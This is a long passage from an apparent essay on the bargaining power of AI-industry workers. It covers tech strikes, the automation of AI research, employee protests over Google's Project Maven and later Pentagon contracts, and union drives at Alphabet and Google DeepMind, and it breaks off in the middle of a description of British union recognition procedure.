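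The strike looks less like a failure in light of the contract that followed. The two sides reached a tentative three-year agreement a month later, on 11 December, according to NewsGuild of New York (2024), the guild's parent union. The contract guaranteed raises and barred dismissal without just cause. Members ratified it that month, and the Times Tech Guild credits the strike and dozens of smaller actions for winning it. Benjamin Harnett, an engineer and union steward, had told The Objective to expect a result like this. He said that in earlier disputes management had insisted it would never improve its offer, then improved it some weeks after staff took action. He also argued that a strike can do harm that readers never see, for instance to targeted advertising and subscriber recruitment.

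Bargaining had already sped up after the vote to authorise the strike, so the timing does not prove that the strike produced the contract. If the strike did help, even though it broke so little, a plausible explanation is that the Times could afford the pay and job security that 700 people wanted, and another strike might have gone worse for it. Staff who want their employer to give up a billion-dollar product are asking for much more, and slow apps would not be enough to win that.

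Tan also has a reason to think that the problem goes beyond one newspaper. Many technology workers are in research and development, where they build future products, so withholding their labour does not reduce present profits. This is true of most research at a frontier lab. It may not make the researchers weak, though, because investors value the lab for the models they expect it to build, and a rival that releases a better model can take its customers. A three-month delay could therefore cost the lab a great deal even if revenue held up. An eight-day strike probably would not, since researchers could make up most of the lost time. Tan's argument is therefore strong for short strikes but much weaker for mass resignation or a long refusal.

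Redwine concludes that each team has to find out for itself where its leverage lies. This advice is useful because a team's members can work out what would fail if they stopped work for a day, a week or three months, and who else knows how to fix it. Redwine considers the largest cloud companies a critical chokepoint in AI, but thinks winning union recognition at firms with hundreds of thousands of workers would take a decade or more. Technology may change a great deal before then.

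### AI that does AI research

Lovely, a journalist who has written a book about the race to automate human work, argued in May 2026 that the leading companies cannot, for now, train better models without their researchers. Those researchers are also trying to automate their own jobs. If they succeed, Lovely argued, they will lose their leverage first, and other workers will lose theirs later, as the new systems learn to do their jobs too. He expects full automation of AI research to take longer than some in the industry predict. He thinks staff can influence which contracts their employers sign, perhaps even through research strikes, but does not expect them to stop the companies from pursuing automation.

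The labs already use AI for most of their coding. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products, up from a few per cent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Anthropic's developers were producing about eight times as much code as before they had coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own). The Decoder (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks this overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 of its employees, the median estimate was that the model then in use had increased their output fourfold, which the company thought was still somewhat too high. Other industries are well behind. Developers at more than 500 organisations put AI's share of their code at about 30 per cent in early 2026, according to DX's *AI-generated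 merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026).

Writing code is only part of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to train a larger system or pause.

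*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports more detailed results from OpenAI that came out in November. Without help, its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a finished model for its users. But they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, so they are already fairly good at a job that gives workers leverage. A training run occupies a great many expensive chips for weeks, so the staff who watch over it are among the few researchers who could cause an immediate loss by walking out.

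These percentages don't measure how much of a researcher's job a lab could do without her, because a project still stops if agents can complete only nine of its ten steps. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that comes closer to the whole job. Owen, Bye and their colleagues at the research group Epoch AI asked recent models to invent a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

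Progress has still sped up. The evaluation group METR independently assessed research at Anthropic in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result, because a tool can double researchers' combined output without being able to replace them.

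In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff consider what replacing all workers would mean for Marxist theory. Marxists have usually held that capital will always need workers, because only human labour creates new value. Some have concluded that workers will always have the upper hand, since they could live without capital but it could not exist without them. *Inhuman Power* questions this because a machine with a general ability to learn and work could do for its owner what a hired worker does now, and a capitalist economy might then continue with very few people in it. The book presents this as a possibility that capital's development tends towards, not as a description of present-day AI. If the argument is right, the premise behind workers' power over production, that capital needs them, is true only for a certain stage of technology.

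Spending at the labs already suggests a shift toward automation. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents. Doing so every working day would cost the company nearly $6 million a year per researcher, far more than most researchers' salaries. Strikes could speed up the shift, because a dispute can lead an employer to pay for a machine that makes another dispute less likely. Marx gives the example of the self-acting mule, which put rebellious spinners out of work.

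### Whether the remaining staff become more powerful

Automation usually removes some tasks before others, and the people who do the remaining tasks may become harder to replace. Silver's history of the assembly line supports this view, since unskilled workers on the line could do more damage by stopping work than the craftsmen before them. The METR result also supports it. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, a lab that goes a week without the people who direct the AI loses about twice as much progress as it would have before.

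The invented lab illustrates when this reply holds. Suppose that automation has reduced its 1,000 researchers to 200, each directing many agents, and that a week of delay now costs $100 million. Eighty of them, the same share as before, threaten to resign over the $200 million contract. If their departure would still delay the next model by 12 weeks, the expected cost to the lab is $600 million, which gives these 80 researchers twice the leverage that 400 had before.

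But the 120 who stay might be able to take over their colleagues' agents. If that cut the delay to three weeks, the expected cost would fall to $150 million and the lab would sign. The outcome depends on how much work the remaining staff can take on, and agents that need less direction let each person take on more. Belfield assumed in 2020 that an AI company could not keep going with a skeleton crew. But the Times got through an election night with about 400 people, and a lab would need fewer people as agents improve.

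Car assembly lines needed thousands of people, so managers could not know or satisfy all of them. A lab that depends on a few dozen can choose them for their loyalty, make them extremely rich, and withdraw their access to its computers within minutes. These people would be powerful as individuals, but the company would have made sure they had little reason to oppose it, and they would be too few to represent anyone else.

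For now, the evidence favours the reply. Agents still fail at much of the difficult work, people still choose what to pursue, and a lab that lost 400 of its best researchers would probably fall behind. Frontier researchers therefore meet the weaker form of the condition if many of them act together and stay away for months. Their power may grow for a while as each directs more agents, but it would fall quickly if agents could also choose what to pursue. The automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to build by March 2028 would still work under human supervision, so it might reduce the number of researchers needed without making all of them replaceable.

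Even now, frontier researchers cannot build an advanced model on their own. They have the expertise, but training one takes billions of dollars' worth of chips and power, which belong to their employers or to cloud companies. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, they needed its computers as well as its salaries. Better AI agents would let a smaller group run a lab, but that group would still need the owners' permission to use the computers.

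## Refusing military contracts: Project Maven and what followed

In 2018, Google employees got the company to give up Project Maven, a military contract that its managers had hoped to expand. Their success is better evidence that AI workers can act as a check than that of OpenAI's staff in November 2023, because the Google employees were opposing a source of revenue, while OpenAI's staff had the support of their company's largest investor. The Google employees' success has proved hard to repeat. In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse classified work for the Pentagon, but Google agreed to it anyway.

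### What Google supplied

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. In March 2018, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, revealed Google's part in the project. The article describes software meant to detect up to 38 categories of objects, including vehicles, in drone footage and to track people as they came and went. Such software learns from images labelled by people and then marks likely objects in new footage, so an analyst can check the flagged images instead of watching for hours. The Pentagon was reportedly using the software against the Islamic State by December 2017.

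A Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine learning software, and that these were for "non-offensive uses only" and unclassified data. By this account, Google was helping a customer use tools that anyone could download. Documents in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) suggest closer involvement. In October 2017, a Google team visited a drone base in California to meet the analysts who would use the system, and its engineers kept working with the military to improve the product, including the user interface.

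Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million. In a September 2017 email, Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, had put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She expected spending to grow to $250 million a year. The Intercept took this last figure to be Google's expected revenue, but Black may have meant the programme's total budget, since she had just distinguished the whole deal from Google's share. She also linked Maven to a plan to move the Pentagon to the cloud, apparently the JEDI contract, worth $10 billion over ten years. On either reading of the $250 million figure, Google wanted Maven mainly for the business it might lead to.

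### The protest of 2018

Google held the contract through another company, ECS Federal, on terms that let Google block any press release. Most employees heard about it in early 2018, when someone shared details on an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron's report followed about a week later.

Greene assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. In an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, employees replied that once Google had delivered it, the military could easily use it to assist in both. According to the full text in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, they demanded that Google cancel the project immediately, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". They also warned that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to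 compete for talent, and wrote that Microsoft and Amazon's participation did not excuse Google's.

About 3,000 people had signed the letter when it became public on 4 April, and the number later rose to about 4,000. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about a dozen employees resigned and more than 1,000 academics signed a separate petition. Tyler Breisacher, a software engineer who resigned, told Business Insider that he had thought about leaving long before, partly because Google had sponsored a conservative conference. Maven was the last of several disappointments for him, so the contract alone does not explain all of these few resignations.

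On 1 June, Greene told cloud staff at a weekly meeting that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019, The Intercept reported. Six days later, Google published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

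The employees did not get everything they asked for. They wanted Google to cancel Maven immediately, but it kept working on the project for another nine months because, as Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, the company "honors its contracts". They wanted a ban on warfare technology, but the principles ruled out only weapons and some surveillance. Google could have argued that Maven complied, since its main purpose was to identify objects, not to injure anyone. The company could also rewrite the principles at any time.

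### Why Google gave way

Business Insider observed that Google's reasons were unclear. The company had some 80,000 employees, so a dozen resignations could not disrupt its operations, and the signatories were only about 5 per cent of the staff. But management also had to consider who might leave next. If replacing an engineer cost $200,000, losing 75 of the 4,000 signatories, fewer than one in fifty, would have cost Google the whole $15 million it expected from the contract. To cancel out the $250 million in revenue from the larger contract it hoped for, 1,250 of them, or nearly a third, would have had to leave. These figures overstate what the contracts were worth, because revenue is not profit, but they show why a petition could win against the smaller contract and might have lost against the larger one.

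The contract's small value therefore explains much of Google's decision to let Maven lapse, but not all of it. Google gave up more than $15 million, because the decision also weakened its chances of winning other military work. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for JEDI, partly because it could not be sure the contract would fit its new principles. Executives had wanted Maven because it could help Google win contracts like JEDI, so they would probably have kept it if employees had not protested.

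Google's leaders worried about bad publicity from the start. In September 2017, before any employee had protested, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned colleagues that news of the contract would be "red meat to the media". The Intercept published her email on 31 May 2018, the day before Greene's announcement. Press coverage was largely a way for employees to exert pressure, so it makes little sense to treat it as a rival explanation for why the contract ended. Journalists learned of Maven from people inside Google, and a revolt at a famous company made a much better story than a small software contract.

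Both kinds of pressure were more effective because Google needed scarce AI specialists, and a reputation for building weapons technology might have deterred some of them. It is impossible to say how many, but the employees raised this concern in their letter, and a rival could have hired those who objected.

Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine Google engineers had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates a customer's computers from other networks. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive government work, but managers postponed it. The engineers had what Silver calls workplace bargaining power, because other projects depended on their task. Their refusal delayed Google's plans more directly than signing a petition could, although the company could eventually assign the task to others.

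Many Google employees were also shareholders, but Maven made up such a small share of the company's revenue that giving it up cost them almost nothing. The protest therefore shows that employees with equity will oppose their employer over a matter of conscience when they stand to lose little money. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if a large part of their savings were at stake.

### Palantir's Maven and Google's return

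Amazon was already running part of Maven on its cloud when Google joined. Palantir, a data analytics company with many military customers, took over Google's work, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The Pentagon later made Palantir's version a core military system with several years of funding. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

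How far the protest succeeded depends on what the protesters wanted. For several years, it achieved the goal of employees who did not want their own work to help drone strikes. It did not keep AI out of military targeting, and there is no sign that Google's departure slowed Maven for long.

Google returned to defence work in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles, as Fortune (2025) reported. Google's *Responsible AI* justifies the revision on the grounds that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by countless organisations, and that "democracies should lead" in a global competition. Under the new version, the company weighs a project's likely benefits against its risks. Engineers can no longer cite a rule against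 weapons projects, though they can still object that a particular project's risks are too great.

The original pledge had lasted less than seven years. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Demis Hassabis, then the head of the lab, helped write the announcement and later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner thinks this cannot be true, and the wording supports him.

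### Dragonfly, Nimbus and Microsoft

Two months after Google gave up Maven, The Intercept revealed that the company was secretly building Project Dragonfly, the censored Chinese search engine over which Jack Poulson resigned. Dragonfly was not a military project, but employees opposed it with the same methods. About 1,400 signed an internal letter asking for more openness and a say in ethical decisions. Human rights groups, members of Congress and Vice President Mike Pence also criticized the plan. In December 2018, The Intercept reported that Google's privacy staff had objected to how engineers were collecting Chinese search data, and that the work had effectively halted because the engineers lost access to the data. A Google executive told the Senate in July 2019 that the company had terminated the project.

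Employees had allies across American politics in that dispute, unlike in the one over Maven, so their share of the credit is harder to estimate. The privacy staff may have mattered more than the 1,400 signatories, because reviewing such projects was part of their job and the engineers could not easily continue without the data.

The next large dispute at Google went much worse for the employees. In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to Israel's government, including its military. Opposition among employees grew after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. On 16 April 2024, some of them held sit-ins at offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google kept the contract and fired 28 employees the next day. The organisers put the total fired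 within a week at about 50. The company said it had dismissed people for disrupting their colleagues' work, but the organisers said some of those fired had only been standing nearby.

In 2018, Google could satisfy the protesters by letting a small contract expire. Nimbus was much larger and had years left to run. When Israeli officials awarded it, they said its terms would prevent the companies from stopping service because of a boycott. Google would have had to break the contract to meet the protesters' main demand.

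Microsoft partly gave way in 2025, after much more specific evidence came out. Employees had campaigned against the company's Israeli contracts for more than a year when, in August, The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Later that month, some employees occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired several people who had protested. In September, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for the unit but kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

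Smith credited The Guardian's reporting, not the staff, for the decision. Some of that reporting relied on company documents and people who worked at Microsoft, so workers probably contributed by leaking as well as by protesting. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

### The letters of 2026

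By early 2026, the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic would not drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk".

In late February, around 800 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their own companies to hold to the same limits. They wrote that the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The people who started the letter, who worked for neither company, had identified the main weakness of the Maven protest, which left the Pentagon free to hire Palantir. If all the companies with the best models refused the same uses, the Pentagon could not turn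 to one when another refused.

The companies did not act together. Sam Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026), but hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic, OpenAI signed its own agreement. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Customers boycotted ChatGPT in protest, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned, as Fortune (2026) reported. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. But OpenAI made this concession to angry customers as well as to its staff, and it kept the contract.

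In a letter on 27 April, more than 600 Google employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google cannot see how the military uses a model on a classified network cut off from the internet, so it could not enforce any limits it negotiated. The same day, Google amended its Pentagon contract to allow its Gemini models on such networks for "any lawful government purpose", Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* reports. On 1 May, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

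The contract states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who said that this language does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use the government wants. On his reading, researchers who build such safeguards cannot rely on them to restrain the Pentagon.

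Turner had tried to change the terms from inside. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and means of oversight, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to policy staff. The senior ones never replied. Turner also hoped that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would threaten to resign, and believes that Dean alone could have stopped the deal. Dean was hard to replace, but his resignation would have had to outweigh Google's whole relationship with the Pentagon. Turner makes a stronger case for his more modest inference that the contract contained no binding concession to the many senior people who had objected, some in public.

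Google did withdraw from one project in February, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. The contest was for a weapons system, whereas the April agreement supplied a general model that the military could use for many things, so Google could give up the contest and still keep the agreement.

| Case | Did the decision change? | Did the work stop? | Did the change last? |
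|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Yes, Google let the contract lapse | No, Palantir took over | Until Google returned to defence work; the weapons pledge ended in 2025 |
| Dragonfly, 2018–19 | Yes, with pressure from politicians too | At Google, but other censored search engines served China | Yes, so far |
| Nimbus sit-ins, 2024 | No | No | No change to keep |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | In part, for some services | Probably not, as the unit moved its data | Too recent to judge |
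| Google and OpenAI letter, February 2026 | Not at Google; OpenAI signed, then promised changes | No | Too recent to judge |
| Google letter, April 2026 | No | No, and seven other companies had agreements | No change to keep |

In every case where a company gave something up, it could separate the disputed work from the rest of its business. Maven was a single contract, Dragonfly a single product, and Unit 8200 a single customer. Employees also knew which colleagues did the work, and those colleagues could refuse. But an engineer who makes Gemini better at reading images improves it for hospitals and the Pentagon at once. She cannot refuse only the military use, so she has to accept it or leave her job.

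### How employers adapted

Google made protest harder to organise after 2018. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company shut down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists. News about Maven had first spread through mailing lists. A DeepMind researcher told the magazine anonymously that many staff in 2026 did not know about the Pentagon agreement or the letter against it, because Google had never clearly announced that it was negotiating. Turner learned from a group chat at a quarter to midnight that the company had signed.

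Dismissals made protest riskier for employees. A third of the April letter's signatories asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who signed the letter, stopped work the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She told the BBC that in principle she may never criticise Google, and that colleagues felt watched and feared for their careers. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Both statements come from *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the BBC's report. Staff may still fear retaliation despite such policies, particularly if they remember the dismissals of 2024.

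Contracts have also changed. Abdalla noted terms against cancelling under pressure, and the 2026 agreement limits Google's freedom to restrict what the customer does. Although managers are free to reject such terms before signing, afterward they can truthfully tell employees that they have no choice.

The government also made refusal riskier. After Anthropic held out, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months, and Anthropic went to court. A company that listened to its engineers in 2018 risked losing a contract, but by 2026 it risked losing other customers too, so employees would have to threaten a greater loss before management gave way. The number of objectors had also fallen. The 600 who signed in April 2026 were about one in 300 of Google's employees, compared with one in 20 over Maven, but the later letter had only just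 appeared when Google signed its deal, and it eventually gathered about a thousand names. Some employees at DeepMind concluded that petitions were no longer enough and turned to a union.

### Who should decide on military use

If the employees had won in 2026, many people who dislike autonomous weapons would still have had reason to object to how they won. Citizens can vote out the government that decides how to defend the country, but they cannot vote out Google's engineers, some of whom are not citizens. A few hundred well-paid specialists who could deny the armed forces a technology would have a power over national policy that nobody had given them. They might use it for other causes, or to refuse help to a country under invasion. Pentagon officials made a similar argument in the dispute with Anthropic, that commercial companies should not dictate how the military uses their products in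 wartime or in preparing for war.

Refusal can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Greene wrote that saving lives was the overarching intent of Google's work on Maven, and a system that identifies vehicles more accurately could in principle spare civilians. If the most careful engineers leave, less careful ones may build it.

Defenders of the employees can answer that declining to do a job does not forbid others from doing it. An elected government may decide to buy a targeting system, but outside conscription it has no right to any particular person's labour. After Google left, the Pentagon hired someone else.

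That answer is convincing for Maven, but only because the protest failed to stop the work. The letter of February 2026 had a more ambitious aim. If every company with a capable model had refused, the Pentagon would have had no supplier, and the employees would have held the veto that their critics fear. The closer a protest comes to stopping the work everywhere, the harder it is for its supporters to say that they are merely declining to take part.

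A stronger reply is that voters have had little say in these decisions. Google and the Pentagon kept Maven quiet, and the public could debate it only because employees spoke to journalists. The phrase "all lawful uses" also depends on what the law covers. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which amounts to mass surveillance, even though the laws against spying on citizens would seem to prohibit it. Congress wrote those laws before the technology existed. Critics can fairly say that it is Congress's job to fill gaps in the law, but until it does, officials are deciding on their own, and an appeal to the voters' will is weaker.

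The government's treatment of Anthropic weakens the objection further. According to Platformer, officials threatened to use a wartime production law to make the company provide its software for uses it had ruled out. If companies are free to choose whether to sell to the military, their employees are entitled to argue about that choice. Officials who punish a company for declining are using state power to settle a contract dispute, rather than stopping an overreaching company from making a decision that belongs to voters.

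Foreign contracts raise a different problem. Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, whose calls Unit 8200 recorded, cannot vote in Israeli elections, so the fact that an elected government ordered the surveillance does not justify it to them. Microsoft's American employees also have no duty to obey that government.

The democratic objection still makes a good case for legislation. Turner draws the same conclusion from his defeat. He found that people with strong principles did not reliably act on them, and he now wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws. Laws limiting military AI would have the authority that engineers lack, and they would apply to Palantir as well as Google without obliging anyone to do military work.

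## Unions in AI companies and what the law lets them bargain over

In April 2026, Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. When the company signed the contract, they had no organisation that could act for them. The fifth of the six conditions for a historical agent is a lasting body through which its members decide and act. Some Google DeepMind staff in London are trying to form such a body, which would be the first recognised union at a frontier lab. But British law would require Google to bargain with them only over pay, hours and holidays, while their main grievance is about who uses their models.

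### Why a petition lapses and a union can last

A petition shows that a group of people agreed on one demand at one time, but it doesn't keep them organised after management answers. Anyone who wants to make a second demand must collect the names again, and by then the organisers may have left or lost their jobs. Any concession is also hard to enforce. Google published its promise about weapons in 2018 in response to the Maven protest, but the promise was a unilateral company policy. When Google deleted it in February 2025, employees could complain but had no agreement to invoke.

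A union continues to exist between disputes. Members' dues pay for organisers and lawyers whom the employer cannot dismiss, and members elect new officers when the old ones leave. A recognised union can also get a concession written into an agreement and renegotiate it when the agreement expires. If the weapons pledge had been part of an American union contract still in force when Google dropped it, the union could have gone to arbitration or to court. The pledge would have had less protection in Britain, where a collective agreement is legally binding only if the parties say so in writing. British workers can still enforce the terms that become part of their individual contracts.

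### The Alphabet Workers Union

On 1 November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees and contractors around the world walked out for part of the day. The New York Times had reported that Google paid a senior executive $90 million when he left, although the company had found a sexual misconduct accusation against him credible. A week after the walkout, Google stopped forcing employees to take sexual harassment claims to private arbitration.

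Two of the organisers, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, later accused managers of retaliating against them, and both left in 2019. That November, Google fired four employees who had been active in protests, saying they had broken its data security rules.

In January 2021, activists announced the Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company. Eidelson (2021), in *Google employees unionize, escalating tension with management*, reported that the union would collect dues, pay organising staff and elect a board, with support from the much larger Communications Workers of America. According to Reuters' *Google workers form small union, eyeing more protests over working conditions*, the union began with more than 200 members, and its backers expected it to protect them better from dismissal. One organiser told Michigan Public (2021) that staff had seen retaliation and that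 the union was "our chance to protect ourselves".

The union admits contractors as well as employees. In 2019, Google had about 121,000 temporary and contract workers and 102,000 employees, so a union of employees alone would have excluded more than half of its workforce.

Alphabet does not recognise the union. An American union gains the legal right to bargain when it wins a majority in a defined group of workers, and 200 people had no prospect of that at a company of Alphabet's size. Bloomberg Government's *Why Google Workers Are Looking for That ‘Union’ Label* (2021) found that workers in the information industry had filed only 247 petitions for recognition in five years, or about 50 a year, compared with about 1,800 a year across all industries. Unions won 51 per cent of the information industry cases, about the usual rate, which suggests that getting to a vote was harder than winning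 one.

The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, argued that the new body shared only its dues with a traditional union. This overstates the difference, since members also elect their leaders and can keep organising after a campaign ends. *Organized Labor Is Key to Governing Big Tech* (Paslaski, 2024) reports that the body had more than 1,400 members by November 2024. That was about seven times the initial number, but still less than 1 per cent of Google's workforce.

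Most of the Alphabet Workers Union's documented gains have gone to contractors. The union reports that 13 people employed through the staffing firm Artech received more than $50,000 in back pay, and that workers at a Google Fiber subcontractor in Kansas City won recognition. It has also campaigned for higher pay for the raters who judge Google's search results. WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals* confirms that the union has negotiated agreements for contractors.

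A case in Texas showed the limits of this approach. YouTube workers employed by the outsourcing firm Cognizant voted to join the union in 2023, and the National Labor Relations Board, the federal labour law agency, ruled that Google was their joint employer. Google appealed. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, quotes Google as arguing that Cognizant should do the bargaining because Google did not control the workers' terms of employment. Google's contract with Cognizant for the work ended in early 2024, and the workers lost their jobs before Google had bargained with them.

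None of these gains changed what Alphabet builds or whom it sells to. The Alphabet Workers Union argues in *Busting union-busting myths* that organised staff can change these things, and cites Google ending its work on Maven and dropping a policy that made people use their real names online. Workers pressured the company in both cases, but before the union existed. The examples are evidence that Google's staff once had influence, but they don't show how much a union adds to it.

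### The drive at Google DeepMind

Two British unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), were already campaigning for recognition across Google's British workforce when Google dropped its weapons pledge. Their reasons were conventional. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cited the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and complaints about pay, performance reviews and grievance procedures.

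The military issue became the main one at DeepMind. The push there began when Alphabet removed the pledge in February 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a report by WIRED. In a May 2026 vote of CWU members at DeepMind, 98 per cent backed requesting recognition, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

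Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, notes that there had been no vote of DeepMind's staff as a whole, although many headlines announced that its workers had voted to unionise. The 98 per cent support among CWU members who voted means little without the number of members. If 200 of 1,000 staff belonged to the CWU and all of them voted, 98 per cent would be 196 people, fewer than one in five of the workforce.

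The organisers want Google to restore the pledge against weapons and surveillance, and to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan that the staff might gain "a seat at the table" in ethics reviews, decisions on deployment or even Alphabet's board. This goes beyond the OpenAI letter of November 2023, whose signatories asked for a different board but didn't ask to sit on it.

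The campaign also plans research strikes, in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. Like other research stoppages, these would probably have to last months to hurt the company. Sofia Liguori, who had resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts, said in December that AI companies cannot withstand strikes because their systems need continuous maintenance, but that the staff were not close to striking (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*).

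Google refused voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a spokesperson described the request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday" and did not mention military work.

The talks went badly. WIRED reports that at the first meeting, human resources representatives interrupted twice while an employee read out a letter. The letter complained that Google was treating the staff as a problem for its human resources department, and accused the company of closing or changing internal chat forums to suppress discussion. Google said that the appropriate people had attended, and later that it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of the union.

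On 12 November, the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides recognition disputes. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The organisers told staff they expected the vote within months. On 1 December, Steinhorn still described it as upcoming and gave no date.

The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) names the same two unions and Google UK Limited, but it concerns an older case. The committee published it in November 2025, a year before the DeepMind application, so it is not evidence that the committee has now ordered a ballot. A decision on the DeepMind application was not overdue by early December either. In an unrelated case about security and reception staff, the committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026) came 29 days after the application. At that pace, the DeepMind unions would hear around 11 December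 whether the committee had accepted their application.

The union would represent about 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles" according to Bot Mutiny, or 1,200 across the whole London office according to Steinhorn, so the two may be counting different groups. Which group is counted matters because recognition applies to a bargaining unit, the defined group for whom the union negotiates.

Employers and unions often disagree about whether a bargaining unit should include managers. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes such a dispute over the British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. At DeepMind, excluding everyone who leads a team could leave out some of the researchers Google would find hardest to replace.

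### Recognition and strikes in Britain

A British employer can recognise a union voluntarily and bargain with it over anything. If the employer refuses, the union can use the statutory procedure, which Parliament made easier in 2026.

1. The union writes to the employer, which has ten working days to reply. If the employer offers to negotiate, as Google did, a further 20 working days follow, and Reuters notes that the two sides can extend them.

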